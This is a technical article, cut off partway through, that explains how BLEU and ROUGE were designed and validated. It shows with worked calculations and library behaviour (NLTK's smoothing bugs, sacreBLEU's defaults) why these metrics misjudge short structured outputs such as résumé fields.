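# Why BLEU and ROUGE mislead when they score structured model outputs

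## How BLEU and ROUGE were built and what they were tested on

BLEU and ROUGE are formulas that score machine-written text by counting the word sequences it shares with a human-written version and converting the count into a number between 0 and 1. A team at IBM published BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. Chin-Yew Lin, of the University of Southern California, published ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate automatic summaries. Both take very little computation, and researchers now use them well beyond those two tasks, including on outputs that aren't prose, such as the names, dates and skills that a language model extracts from a résumé.

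The candidate is the text being evaluated, and the reference is the text that counts as correct. A metric first splits both into tokens, which are usually words, numbers and punctuation marks. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "senior data engineer" contains three unigrams (1-grams), two bigrams (2-grams) and one trigram (3-gram).

A structured output is an output that consists of named fields with values. Models often write it in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. A parsed résumé might look like this:

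```
{
  "name": "Ana Kovac",
  "job_title": "data engineer",
  "employer": "Hartmann Logistics",
  "start_date": "2019-03",
  "skills": ["Python", "SQL"]
}
```

A field is a named slot and its value, for example "start date" and "2019-03". People normally use such a record field by field rather than reading it as a passage. A recruiter, for instance, filters applicants by skill or computes years of experience from the dates. Most values are one or two words long, and most are either right or wrong, apart from differences in format.

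### From matching words to a BLEU score

Around 2000, developers of translation systems changed their programs daily and wanted to know whether each change had helped, but human evaluation could take weeks or months. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy"), a substitute that a computer could run at any time. Their premise was that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one, so they needed a way to measure closeness.

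The obvious candidate is precision, the share of the candidate's tokens that also occur in a reference. It is easy to fool. Take the candidate "the the the the the the the" and two references, "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven tokens occur in a reference, so the precision is 7/7. Papineni and colleagues therefore capped the credit for each word at the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference:

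$$\text{Count}_{clip} = \min(\text{Count},\ \text{Max\_Ref\_Count})$$

"The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so only two of the seven copies count as matches and the score drops to 2/7. The same rule applies to longer n-grams. The bigram "the the" occurs in neither reference, so the bigram score is 0.

This is modified n-gram precision. In a more realistic example, a good translation of a Chinese sentence matched 17 of 18 unigrams and 10 of 17 bigrams, while a poor one matched 8 of 14 unigrams and 1 of 13 bigrams. "BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" treats unigram matches as a sign of adequacy, meaning that the right content is there, and longer matches as a sign of fluency.

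For a whole test set, the definition is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C}\ \sum_{g \in C} \text{Count}_{clip}(g)}{\sum_{C}\ \sum_{g \in C} \text{Count}(g)}$$

where *C* runs over the candidate sentences and *g* over the n-grams in each. The order of operations matters a good deal here. The formula adds up the matches from every sentence and only then divides, once. A sentence without a single matching 4-gram adds nothing to the numerator, but other sentences make up for it. This is corpus-level BLEU. Sentence-level BLEU, which many people compute instead, does the whole calculation separately for each output and then usually averages the results.

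BLEU then combines the precisions for different n into one number. Precision falls roughly exponentially as n grows, because long exact matches are rare, so unigram precision would dominate a plain average. Papineni and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithms, which is equivalent to taking a geometric mean. They stopped at n = 4 because that gave the best agreement with their English-speaking judges, although 3 and 5 did about as well.

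Precision alone can still give a perfect score to a candidate that is far too short. A candidate that consists only of the words "of the" gets 2/2 on unigrams and 1/1 on bigrams against references that contain the phrase. The usual remedy is recall, the share of the reference's tokens that the candidate reproduces. "BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" rejects recall because a sentence can have several good translations. Suppose the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more reference words than "I always do", but it is plainly a worse translation. A good translation uses only one of the synonyms, so a formula that rewards recall over all the references would favor the worse candidate.

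None of this applies to a start date in a résumé, because the field has one correct value, recall is simple to compute, and a parser that leaves the date out omits information its user needed.

In place of recall, BLEU has a brevity penalty. Let *c* be the total length of all the candidates, and let *r* be the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference whose length is closest to the candidate's. Then

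$$BP = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

and the full formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right)$$

BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score by about a tenth when the output is 90% of the reference length, and by almost two thirds when it is half the length. The penalty depends only on length, so it is the same whichever words are missing. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) called it a stop-gap for the lack of recall.

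An example in the same paper shows the whole calculation. A system translated a sentence about a prisoner's transfer as "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane", followed by some garbled words about Miami. The candidate has 18 tokens, counting punctuation. It matches 15 of 18 unigrams, 10 of 17 bigrams, 5 of 16 trigrams and 3 of 15 4-grams against four references, so the precisions are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20. Their geometric mean is about 0.42. One of the references also has 18 tokens, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the final score is also about 0.42.

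Callison-Burch and colleagues then cut the candidate wherever two neighbouring words didn't form a matching bigram, and shuffled the pieces. One result begins "which will he was, when taken" and gets the same score as the original, because cutting at those points breaks no match. A candidate of *k* tokens with *b* matching bigrams has at least (*k* − *b*)! such rearrangements, which here is 8!, or 40,320. For some sentences from a 2005 evaluation, the number exceeded 10⁷³. The words "when" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so replacing them with any other two unmatched words wouldn't change the score either.

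### The experiment of 2002

A formula this crude needs evidence that its scores track something people care about. Papineni and colleagues gathered theirs on about 500 sentences from 40 general news stories, translated from Chinese into English. They compared five "systems". Three were commercial translation programs (S1, S2 and S3). The other two were people: H1, who was a native speaker of neither language, and H2, a native speaker of English. Against two reference translations, the BLEU scores were:

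| Translator | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Program S1 | 0.0527 |
| Program S2 | 0.0829 |
| Program S3 | 0.0930 |
| Person H1 (not a native speaker) | 0.1934 |
| Person H2 (native English speaker) | 0.2571 |

Even the best human translator scored only about a quarter of the maximum against two references. The same translator's score rose to 0.3468 with four references, because more references offer more chances to match. A BLEU score is therefore meaningful only when compared with other systems' scores on the same sentences and references, and the BLEU paper warns against comparing scores across evaluations with different numbers of references.

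"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" tested whether the gaps between systems were statistically significant by splitting the test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences and computing BLEU on each block. The gaps between systems next to each other in the ranking were all significant, including the small one between S2 and S3. The ranking stayed the same when each story had a single reference, picked at random from four translators' versions.

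Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States, none of them professional translators, then rated 250 translations (five versions each of 50 sentences) from 1 to 5. BLEU correlated with the English speakers' average ratings at 0.99 and with the Chinese speakers' at 0.96.

These correlations are striking, but each rests on only five data points, and two of the five are people who scored far above all the machines. Two well-separated clusters will give a high correlation almost regardless of how the points are arranged within each cluster. The English speakers judged only readability and fluency. The Chinese speakers could check the translation against the original, and they could not reliably tell H1 and H2 apart, although BLEU scored H2 well ahead. "BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" suggests that this group may have cared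 more about adequacy than fluency. If so, BLEU was already tracking the style of the English somewhat better than its faithfulness to the Chinese.

"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" says in a footnote that BLEU needs to match human judgment only when averaged over a test corpus, and that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgment. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily on the longer n-grams if all the references read "economy of East Asia", even though its phrase is perfectly good. Such accidents were expected to cancel out, since they affect every system alike and the references come from translators with different styles.

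BLEU takes the geometric mean of four precisions, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. Papineni and colleagues set this problem aside in the other footnote because they expected a zero to be "an extremely rare event in test corpora of reasonable size". This is surely right for 500 sentences of news, because they contain thousands of 4-grams and some will match. But a short value such as the job title "data engineer" contains no 4-grams, so people who compute BLEU on single short values have to add smoothing, a rule for replacing the zeros. The 2002 experiment did not include one.

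### ROUGE: recall for summaries

Papineni and colleagues closed by suggesting that BLEU could be adapted to summaries. Lin and a colleague, Eduard Hovy, showed in 2003 that similar counts worked there, and the following year Lin, in *ROUGE*, presented a family of such measures. The main change was to put recall back. A summary has to cover the important content of a document, so it makes sense to ask how much of the reference turned up in the candidate:

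$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{S \in \text{References}}\ \sum_{g \in S} \text{Count}_{match}(g)}{\sum_{S \in \text{References}}\ \sum_{g \in S} \text{Count}(g)}$$

Here *g* runs over the n-grams of each reference summary *S*. ROUGE-1 counts single tokens and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. Each value of n gives its own score, and these scores are not combined in a geometric mean, so a lack of matching 4-grams doesn't affect ROUGE-1. With several references, Lin's software scores the candidate against each one and keeps the highest score, which largely avoids the problem with synonyms that had discouraged the BLEU team from using recall.

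ROUGE-L drops the fixed n. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference *X* of *m* tokens and a candidate *Y* of *n* tokens,

$$R = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

The factor β sets the balance between recall *R* and precision *P*. At β = 1 they weigh equally.

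Lin's example uses the reference "police killed the gunman". Under ROUGE-L, the candidate "police kill the gunman" scores 3/4 because it shares three tokens with the reference in order. The candidate "the gunman kill police", which reverses who killed whom, shares only two in order and scores 2/4. ROUGE-2 scores the two candidates equally, since each shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference. Lin took this as a sign that ROUGE-L can work reliably on single sentences. ROUGE-L does rank the candidates correctly here, but it still gives half the maximum score to a sentence that reverses the facts.

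In the evaluations that Lin used for testing, β was so large that the score reflected only recall, so extra words in the candidate did not lower it. This was harmless for summaries, because the task fixed their length in advance and a system couldn't raise its score by writing more. A résumé parser has no such limit. If an evaluator scored its skills field by recall alone, the parser could list every skill it had ever encountered without lowering its score.

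### What the summarisation data showed

Lin had much more data than the BLEU team. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarisation contests sponsored by the US standards institute NIST, had collected human judgments on between 6 and 18 systems per task from 2001 to 2003. Lin computed 17 versions of ROUGE and correlated each system's average score with its average human score. These are the results for three of the versions, with one reference and the words left as they were:

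| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, 100 words (2001) | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One document, 100 words (2002) | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One document, about 10 words (2003) | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several documents, 100 words (2001) | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several documents, 100 words (2002) | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
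| Several documents, 100 words (2003) | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The results for summaries of several documents are clearly weaker. Lin thought this might be because too few summaries were judged. The table fits that explanation fairly well, but the task may simply be harder to score by overlap.

Lin's results for ten-word summaries are the most relevant to structured output, because field values are also short. On these headline-like texts, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L did about as well as in any other test, but longer n-grams did worse. Their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.75 for bigrams, 0.64 for 4-grams and 0.51 for 9-grams. In a smaller 2002 test, with only six systems and ten-word summaries of several documents, the correlation was 0.71 for ROUGE-1, −0.25 for 5-grams and zero for anything longer. Shortness alone therefore doesn't break ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L, but it does undermine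 any score that relies on 4-grams, as BLEU always does.

These favorable results have limits. Ten words is still several times the length of a job title, and each correlation compares system averages over 624 summaries, so it doesn't show whether ROUGE-1 scored any particular headline accurately.

The other limit is that the DUC judges also measured overlap with a reference, though in content rather than in words. They went through one human-written summary unit by unit and estimated what percentage of each unit's content the candidate covered. The average of these estimates was the candidate's score. As Lin describes the procedure, the judges deducted nothing for false statements that the candidate added. A high correlation with these scores is a real achievement for a metric that counts words, but it isn't evidence that ROUGE can detect factual errors.

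### Later checks on both metrics

The first serious evidence against BLEU came from NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-English translation, which Callison-Burch and colleagues analysed. The entry that human judges ranked first of seven came sixth by BLEU. That entry was unusual because English speakers had picked among machine-made phrase translations and edited the result. BLEU explained 14% of the variance in the adequacy ratings when the entry was included and 87% when it was excluded.

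One pair of sentences from that evaluation shows how this can happen. In the reference translation, Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference after the King of Jordan had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. The winning entry used "will not attend" and "interfering", which are correct but don't match "boycott" and "meddling". A rival's translation did not convey that he would stay away. The rival matched 27 unigrams and ten 4-grams, while the winner matched 24 and 12. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges gave the winner 5 and 4 for adequacy and the rival 3 and 2.

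Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways. They advised against using it to compare systems built on very different principles, or to measure improvements that occur only rarely in a test set.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) borrowed the methods of medical reviews, with fixed search terms and inclusion rules, and found 34 papers that reported 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations. Doctors may judge an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood only because studies have shown that this measure predicts how patients fare. BLEU is also a stand-in measure and needs the same sort of evidence. Following a German medical institute's criteria, Reiter classed a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower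 as low.

When researchers compared whole translation systems, most correlations between BLEU scores and human evaluations were medium or high, but for individual translated texts they were poor. For other systems that generate language, the correlations were poor at both levels. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports BLEU as a diagnostic tool for developers of machine translation, the use its inventors proposed. It does not support using BLEU for other tasks, for judging individual texts, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim.

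Two further findings of the review make it risky to assume that BLEU will work in a new setting. First, the correlations varied widely even when the task stayed the same. In ten successive years of one annual contest, with news text and the same two languages, the correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German to English and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English to German. Second, only one of the 34 papers tested what matters for a résumé record, which is how well people can do a task using the output. It compared this with systems' BLEU scores, and all the correlations were low or negative.

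Reviews and tests since 2018 have mostly sharpened this picture:

- *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) looked at why metrics appear to agree so well with people. Correlations as high as 0.9 came from large groups of translation systems, and outliers had a disproportionate effect on them. Among just the four best systems, some correlations turned negative.
- ROUGE has the same weakness. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, restricted the comparison to pairs of systems with the small score differences that are common in practice. Their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment was then near 0.
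- Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, went back over how each metric's inventors had validated it, and list only system-level tests for both BLEU and ROUGE. Later studies of ROUGE contradict one another. One found ROUGE-1 the weakest version on news summaries, while another, on different data, found it the best.

The most recent large test of BLEU on machine translation, the task it was built for, gave slightly more favourable results. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared dozens of metrics, including large language models acting as judges. Over the 14 language pairs that had references, BLEU scored 0.770 on a measure of how well a metric agrees with people about which of two systems is better. COMET-22, which was trained on human ratings, scored 0.709. The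 organisers were surprised by how well the overlap metrics did.

On individual segments, where a metric must pick the better of two translations of the same passage, BLEU scored 0.543 and the best metric scored 0.558. But a control metric that uses neither the source text nor the reference, and so cannot check correctness, scored 0.494. BLEU's good results also don't hold for every language. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports that BLEU's agreement with human rankings was close to random from Spanish to Esperanto and moderate in the other direction.

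All of this evidence is about prose. *What Are We Measuring in NLG* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey of evaluation practice, collected 14,171 papers but deliberately excluded tasks whose outputs can be checked for exact correctness. A résumé record can be checked that way, and neither the 2002 correlations nor anything in Reiter's review supports reporting BLEU for one.

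### What the formulas take for granted

The designs make sense if three things hold, and for translations and summaries they more or less do.

BLEU gives partial credit, is designed to use several references, and leaves out recall because a sentence can have many acceptable translations. If ten translators would write ten different sentences, a candidate that shares half its phrases with one of them may well be as good as any, so partial overlap is at least weak evidence of quality. A start date doesn't allow comparable variation. "March 2019" and "2019-03" state the same fact, though a metric may or may not treat them as equivalent. "March 2018" shares a token with "March 2019" but is a different date.

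Papineni and colleagues also said explicitly that BLEU misjudges individual sentences and that its strength comes from averaging out those errors over many sentences. This works only if the errors affect all systems about equally, as with "East Asian economy". Mistakes in extracted records are often systematic. A parser that always confuses the date of a degree with the start date of a job makes the same error in every résumé, and each time the error lowers the BLEU or ROUGE score only slightly, because the rest of the record still matches. A larger test set makes the score more precise but doesn't correct this problem.

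Finally, the metrics work only if every token matters about equally. Babych and Hartley (2004) identified this as a serious problem in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, two years after BLEU was published. They compared two programs' translations of a French sentence about thirty-eight company heads under investigation. Both translations matched the same number of reference words, so plain word counts scored them equally, even though one program's matches included "heads" and "confrontation" while the other's included "case" and "had" instead.

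Across the four systems for which Babych and Hartley had human ratings, BLEU correlated with fluency at 0.98 but with adequacy at only 0.59. The system with the lowest adequacy rating had the second-highest BLEU score. When they gave more weight to words characteristic of a particular text and measured recall instead of precision, the correlation with adequacy rose above 0.9. Four systems are too few for statistical significance, but Lin found a similar effect with ROUGE. In the 2001 test on summaries of several documents, ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgments rose from 0.48 to 0.86 when Lin removed common function words such as "the" and "of".

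Some words matter more than others, which makes the score less informative for prose, but in a structured record those words can decide whether the record is usable at all. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) lists incorrect names and numbers among the errors that automatic metrics fail to capture, and names and numbers make up most of a résumé record. If the evaluator scores the raw JSON, the field labels, quotation marks and brackets may also count as tokens, and even a parser that gets every value wrong will usually get those right.

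## How smoothing changes BLEU on values of one to three words

If a parser correctly extracts the job title "senior data engineer", the first three precisions in the BLEU formula are 3/3, 2/2 and 1/1. The title has no 4-grams, so the fourth is 0/0. BLEU uses the logarithms of all four, so its score for this correct answer is undefined. Software usually returns 0. NLTK (the Natural Language Toolkit), a popular Python library, has an automatic test, *test bleu*, that compares "John loves Mary" with itself using n-grams of up to four tokens and checks that the score is 0.

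Smoothing removes such zeros, but it was designed for text that has 4-grams and matches none of them. A translated sentence of 20 tokens has 17 4-grams. If none of them occurs in the reference, the 4-gram precision is 0/17, which is evidence about the translation. A two-word job title has no 4-grams, so its precision is 0/0, which is not evidence about the title. It isn't obvious that a rule for raising 0/17 should also apply to 0/0, and programmers have handled 0/0 in several incompatible ways.

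### Seven rules for replacing a zero

Chen and Cherry (2014) compared seven smoothing methods in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. If the candidate contains $l_n$ n-grams and $m_n$ of them match the reference, its n-gram precision is $p_n = m_n / l_n$. A prime marks a smoothed count, and $\text{len}(T)$ is the candidate's length in tokens. In methods 3 and 4, *j* is 1 for the shortest n-gram length without a match, 2 for the next, and so on.

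| Method | Rule | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $m'_n = \epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ | lengths without a match |
| 2 | $m'_n = m_n + 1$ and $l'_n = l_n + 1$ | all lengths from 2 up |
| 3 | $m'_n = 1/2^{\,j}$ | lengths without a match |
| 4 | $m'_n = \left(\ln \text{len}(T) / K\right)^{j}$, with $K = 5$ | lengths without a match |
| 5 | $m'_n = (m'_{n-1} + m_n + m_{n+1})/3$, with $m'_0 = m_1 + 1$ | all lengths |
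| 6 | $p_n = (m_n + \alpha\, p^0_n)/(l_n + \alpha)$, with $p^0_n = p_{n-1}^2 / p_{n-2}$ and $\alpha = 5$ | lengths from 3 up |
| 7 | method 4, then method 5 | all lengths |

Lin, who invented ROUGE, and Franz Josef Och proposed method 2. NIST's official scoring script uses method 3. Gao and He proposed method 6 in 2013, and Chen and Cherry added methods 4, 5 and 7.

Method 5 assumes that match counts for neighbouring values of n should be similar, so it replaces each count with the average of itself and its neighbours. Its starting value, $m_1 + 1$, keeps the counts for a perfect match unchanged. For example, a correct four-token text has match counts 4, 3, 2 and 1, each of which already equals that average. Method 6 extrapolates from the precisions for shorter n-grams. If the unigram precision is 0.8 and the bigram precision is 0.4, it estimates a trigram precision of 0.2 and combines this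 estimate with the real counts, giving it the weight of five extra trigrams.

Method 4 matters most for extracted records, because researchers have used it to score them. Chen and Cherry were worried that smoothing inflates the precisions of short translations, since a replacement count of 1/2 raises precision a lot when the candidate contains only one or two n-grams of that length. They therefore made the replacement smaller for shorter candidates. For the first n-gram length with no matches, it is 1/2 at about 12 tokens, the same as in method 3, but only 0.22 at three tokens and 0.14 at two. At one token, the algorithm divides by ln 1, which is zero. Reducing the count for short outputs is reasonable if they are probably bad translations that left things out, but most correct field values are short too.

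### How much the rules helped with translation

Chen and Cherry used human judgments from the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest. They set the free parameters on data from 2008 and tested on 2012 and 2013, with translations between English and five other languages. The measure was Kendall's τ. For every pair of translations of the same segment in which people preferred one, they checked whether BLEU preferred the same one:

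$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{agreements} + \text{disagreements}}$$

A tie in BLEU counted as half an agreement and half a disagreement. The test sets contained about 317,000 pairs into English and 269,000 out of English.

| Method | τ, into English | τ, out of English |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.165 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.224 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.224 | 0.178 |
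| 4 | 0.228 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.234 | 0.184 |
| 6 | 0.230 | 0.182 |
| 7 | 0.236 | 0.187 |

A τ of 0.165 means that BLEU matched human judgments on about 58% of the pairs, and 0.236 means about 62%. Smoothing helps, but sentence-level BLEU is still a weak measure of the quality of individual translations. The best and worst smoothing rules differ by less than one percentage point.

The choice of smoothing rule mattered even less for ranking whole systems. Corpus-level BLEU needs no smoothing on a test set of normal size, so Chen and Cherry averaged the smoothed sentence scores, weighted by reference length. In 13 of 14 cases, the rank correlation with human judgments was the same as without smoothing. For translation into English, it was 0.887 with every rule. The rules also made little difference to tuning, the process of adjusting a translation program's internal weights to make its output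 score as high as possible. With a small set of weights, no two rules led to significantly different results. With nearly 7,000 weights, method 7 beat no smoothing in three of four tests, but in the fourth, every rule did worse than no smoothing.

Chen and Cherry say the rankings are stable because all seven smoothing rules give relatively low scores to the sentences that need smoothing, and these scores have little effect on the larger average. In a test set of job titles, dates and skills, almost every value needs smoothing, so smoothed scores make up nearly all of the average. The stable rankings therefore don't show that any smoothing rule will do for these values.

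### Correct values that score 0.18

Every formula in the table except those for methods 2 and 6 divides by $l_n$, which is 0 when the candidate is too short to contain any n-grams of length $n$. A programmer therefore has to decide what 0/0 should be. Lee, Li and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, set the denominator to at least 1, so a length with no n-grams counts as 0 matches out of 1.

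Under method 1, a correct three-token value has precisions of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, and their geometric mean is $0.1^{1/4} = 0.56$. A correct one-token value has three missing lengths and scores $(0.1^3)^{1/4} = 0.18$. The next table gives the scores of correct values under every rule. The first three columns of numbers use Chen and Cherry's formulas, with each missing length counted as 0 out of 1, and the last three use NLTK's current code.

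| Method | Formula, 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | NLTK, 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 4 | undefined | 0.23 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.96 | error | error | 1.00 |
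| 7 | undefined | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

All these values are correct, so their scores differ only because of their length and the smoothing method. NLTK departs from Chen and Cherry's formulas in methods 4 to 7. In method 5, and therefore also in method 7, it averages precisions where Chen and Cherry average counts. In method 6, it stops with an error about missing bigrams, but the code checks trigrams, so it rejects a correct two-token value even though its bigram matches.

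When the candidate and the reference are both single tokens, smoothed BLEU is exact match multiplied by a constant, because a match scores that constant and a mismatch scores 0. Under method 1 the constant is 0.18, so an average of 0.15 on such a field means that about 84% of the values are correct, which few readers of a results table would guess.

Mixing values of different lengths is a worse problem, because a long wrong value can outscore a short correct one. Suppose the reference is "senior data engineer" and the parser returns "senior data analyst". The unigram and bigram precisions are 2/3 and 1/2, and method 3 replaces the zero trigram and 4-gram precisions with 1/2 and 1/4, for a score of 0.45. The correct skill "Python" scores 0.35. Method 1 also scores the wrong job title higher, at 0.24 against 0.18 for "Python".

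If the tokenizer splits only at spaces, three of the six values in the sample record at the beginning have one token and three have two. A parser that gets all six right has an average BLEU of 0.25 under method 1, 0.47 under method 3 and 0.65 under method 2.

### What other software does with a missing 4-gram

sacreBLEU, a scoring program that many translation researchers use, smooths with method 3 by default, and yet a correct value of fewer than four tokens gets 0. The reason is the order of the steps. In sacreBLEU's *bleu.py*, the loop over n-gram lengths stops at the first length of which the candidate has none, before it reaches the smoothing step, and the remaining precisions stay at zero. A comment in the code calls the result "technically undefined".

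sacreBLEU also has an option, `effective_order`, that fixes this by using only the n-gram lengths that fit in the candidate. Every correct value then gets 100 on sacreBLEU's scale of 0 to 100. The option is off by default, although sacreBLEU prints a recommendation to turn it on when someone scores a single sentence. Switching to smoothing method 2 also gives 100, because sacreBLEU adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of 0/0 and gets 1/1. NLTK applies the same rule to 0/1 and gets 1/2, which leads to the scores of 0.59 to 0.84 in the table. NLTK has a similar option, `auto_reweigh`, which is also off by default.

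If someone has to compute BLEU on short values, `effective_order` is the most sensible option described here, but it fixes only the scores of correct values. If the output is "March 2018" and the reference is "March 2019", the unigram precision and smoothed bigram precision are both 1/2, so the output still gets a BLEU score of 50 despite the wrong year.

By contrast, the `evaluate` library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and evaluation tools, uses n-grams up to four and no smoothing by default, according to its *Metric Card for BLEU*. The card's example shows that the library pools the counts from all the outputs, although the card describes the result as an average of scores for individual segments. In the example, a four-token text and a three-token text are both correct, and the score is 1.0. An average would be 0.5, because the three-token text scores 0 by itself. With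 pooled counts, the four-token text supplies the only 4-gram in the set, so it alone determines the 4-gram precision for both.

Pooling n-gram counts across a field can give badly misleading BLEU scores when most of the values are short. For example, a test set might contain 100 job titles, 99 with two tokens and one with four. Parser A gets all 99 short titles right but gets the last word of the long one wrong. Its pooled 4-gram precision is 0/1, so its BLEU score is 0. Parser B gets the second word of every short title wrong and only the long title right. Its pooled precisions for 1-grams through 4-grams are 103/202, 3/102, 2/2 and 1/1, so its BLEU score is 0.35.

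### The troubled history of NLTK's method 4

The scores that a researcher gets from method 4 depend on the NLTK version as well as the rule. For correct values, they have changed as follows, with the published formula in the last row for comparison:

| Version | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2.2 to 3.4 | error | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 3.5 (April 2020) | error | 3.11 | 1.66 |
| 3.6 (April 2021) | error | 0.22 | 0.58 |
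| Current code | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Chen and Cherry's formula | undefined | 0.23 | 0.68 |

In *ZeroDivisionError when computing bleu_score*, the user betterenvi reported that scoring with method 4 crashed the program in version 3.2.5. The code divided by the logarithm of the output's length, which is 0 when the length is 1, so any one-word output would cause a crash. One participant in the discussion doubted that method 4 made sense for such outputs at all.

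Version 3.5 introduced a more serious fault because it produced numbers instead of a crash. The code had the fraction upside down. It computed the 4-gram precision of a correct three-token value as

$$\frac{3 + 5/\ln 3}{1} = 7.55$$

or 755%, when no precision can exceed 100%. Earlier versions had used the reciprocal of this numerator, which stays below 1 but isn't Chen and Cherry's formula either. A bug report to NLTK pointed out that precisions could exceed 500% on outputs of fewer than four tokens. The people who found the fault were studying summaries of program code. They were Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, and they also wrote the correction that NLTK released in version 3.6.

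The correction brought the scores back below 1, but it still doesn't match the published rule. Chen and Cherry multiply the divisor by $K/\ln \text{len}(T)$ at each successive zero, instead of by method 3's factor of 2. NLTK keeps the factor of 2 and applies $K/\ln \text{len}(T)$ only once, so the *j*-th replacement is $\ln \text{len}(T)/(2^j K)$. The example in NLTK's *Sample usage for bleu* compares "It is ." with a longer sentence about quiet contemplation and gives a score of 4.43 out of 100, but the published formula gives 5.10.

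Crashes on one-word outputs took longer to fix. The first patch skipped the smoothing step for them, which avoided the division by zero, but a GitHub user found that the program then crashed when it tried to take the logarithm of 0. The release notes of NLTK (2023) list a fix in version 3.6.6, from December 2021. The current code of Lee and colleagues leaves zero precisions out of the sum of logarithms, so a one-word output is scored only on its unigram precision, and a correct one gets a perfect 1.00.

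This smoothing can give an incomplete value a higher score than a correct one. Suppose the name in a résumé is "Ana Kovac". A parser that returns the full name scores 0.22. One that returns only "Ana" has a unigram precision of 1, no other terms in the sum, and a brevity penalty of $e^{1-2/1} = 0.37$, so it scores 0.37. On a set of two-word names, a parser that drops every surname therefore scores higher than one that makes no mistakes.

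NLTK's developers had met the same problem before, in BLEU without smoothing. An early report to NLTK described a correct three-token output that scored 0, while one with a wrong last token scored 0.76. The 0.76 is $(2/3 \cdot 1/2)^{1/4}$, the result of dropping the two zero precisions. In the discussion under NLTK's *A weird edge case for bleu scoring*, a maintainer answered a similar complaint by saying that unsmoothed BLEU was never meant for single sentences. Another participant replied that dropping a zero makes an output with no matches of some length score higher than an output with one such match. The developers accepted this and now replace the zero with a tiny positive number, which makes the score practically 0. Method 4 again drops the zeros for one-word outputs. Someone who later linked to that discussion from another project chose method 4 "since that seems to be a favorite".

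The library's tests don't catch any of this. The test for a one-word output under method 4 uses a word that doesn't occur in the reference and doesn't check the resulting score.

### Code summaries and commit messages

The effect of these choices on published results is best documented in software engineering, where models write English descriptions of program code. These descriptions are prose, but many are only a few words long.

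Shi and colleagues scored the outputs of five models with six variants of BLEU that earlier papers had used. On a set of Java methods, the model Deepcom scored anywhere from 12.14 to 40.18 for the same summaries. The top figure owes a lot to an NLTK fault, since that variant used the old version that dropped zeros. Among the four variants that didn't depend on a faulty version, the range was 12.14 to 22.26, which is still a wide one. The outputs of another model, CodeNN, show the faults directly:

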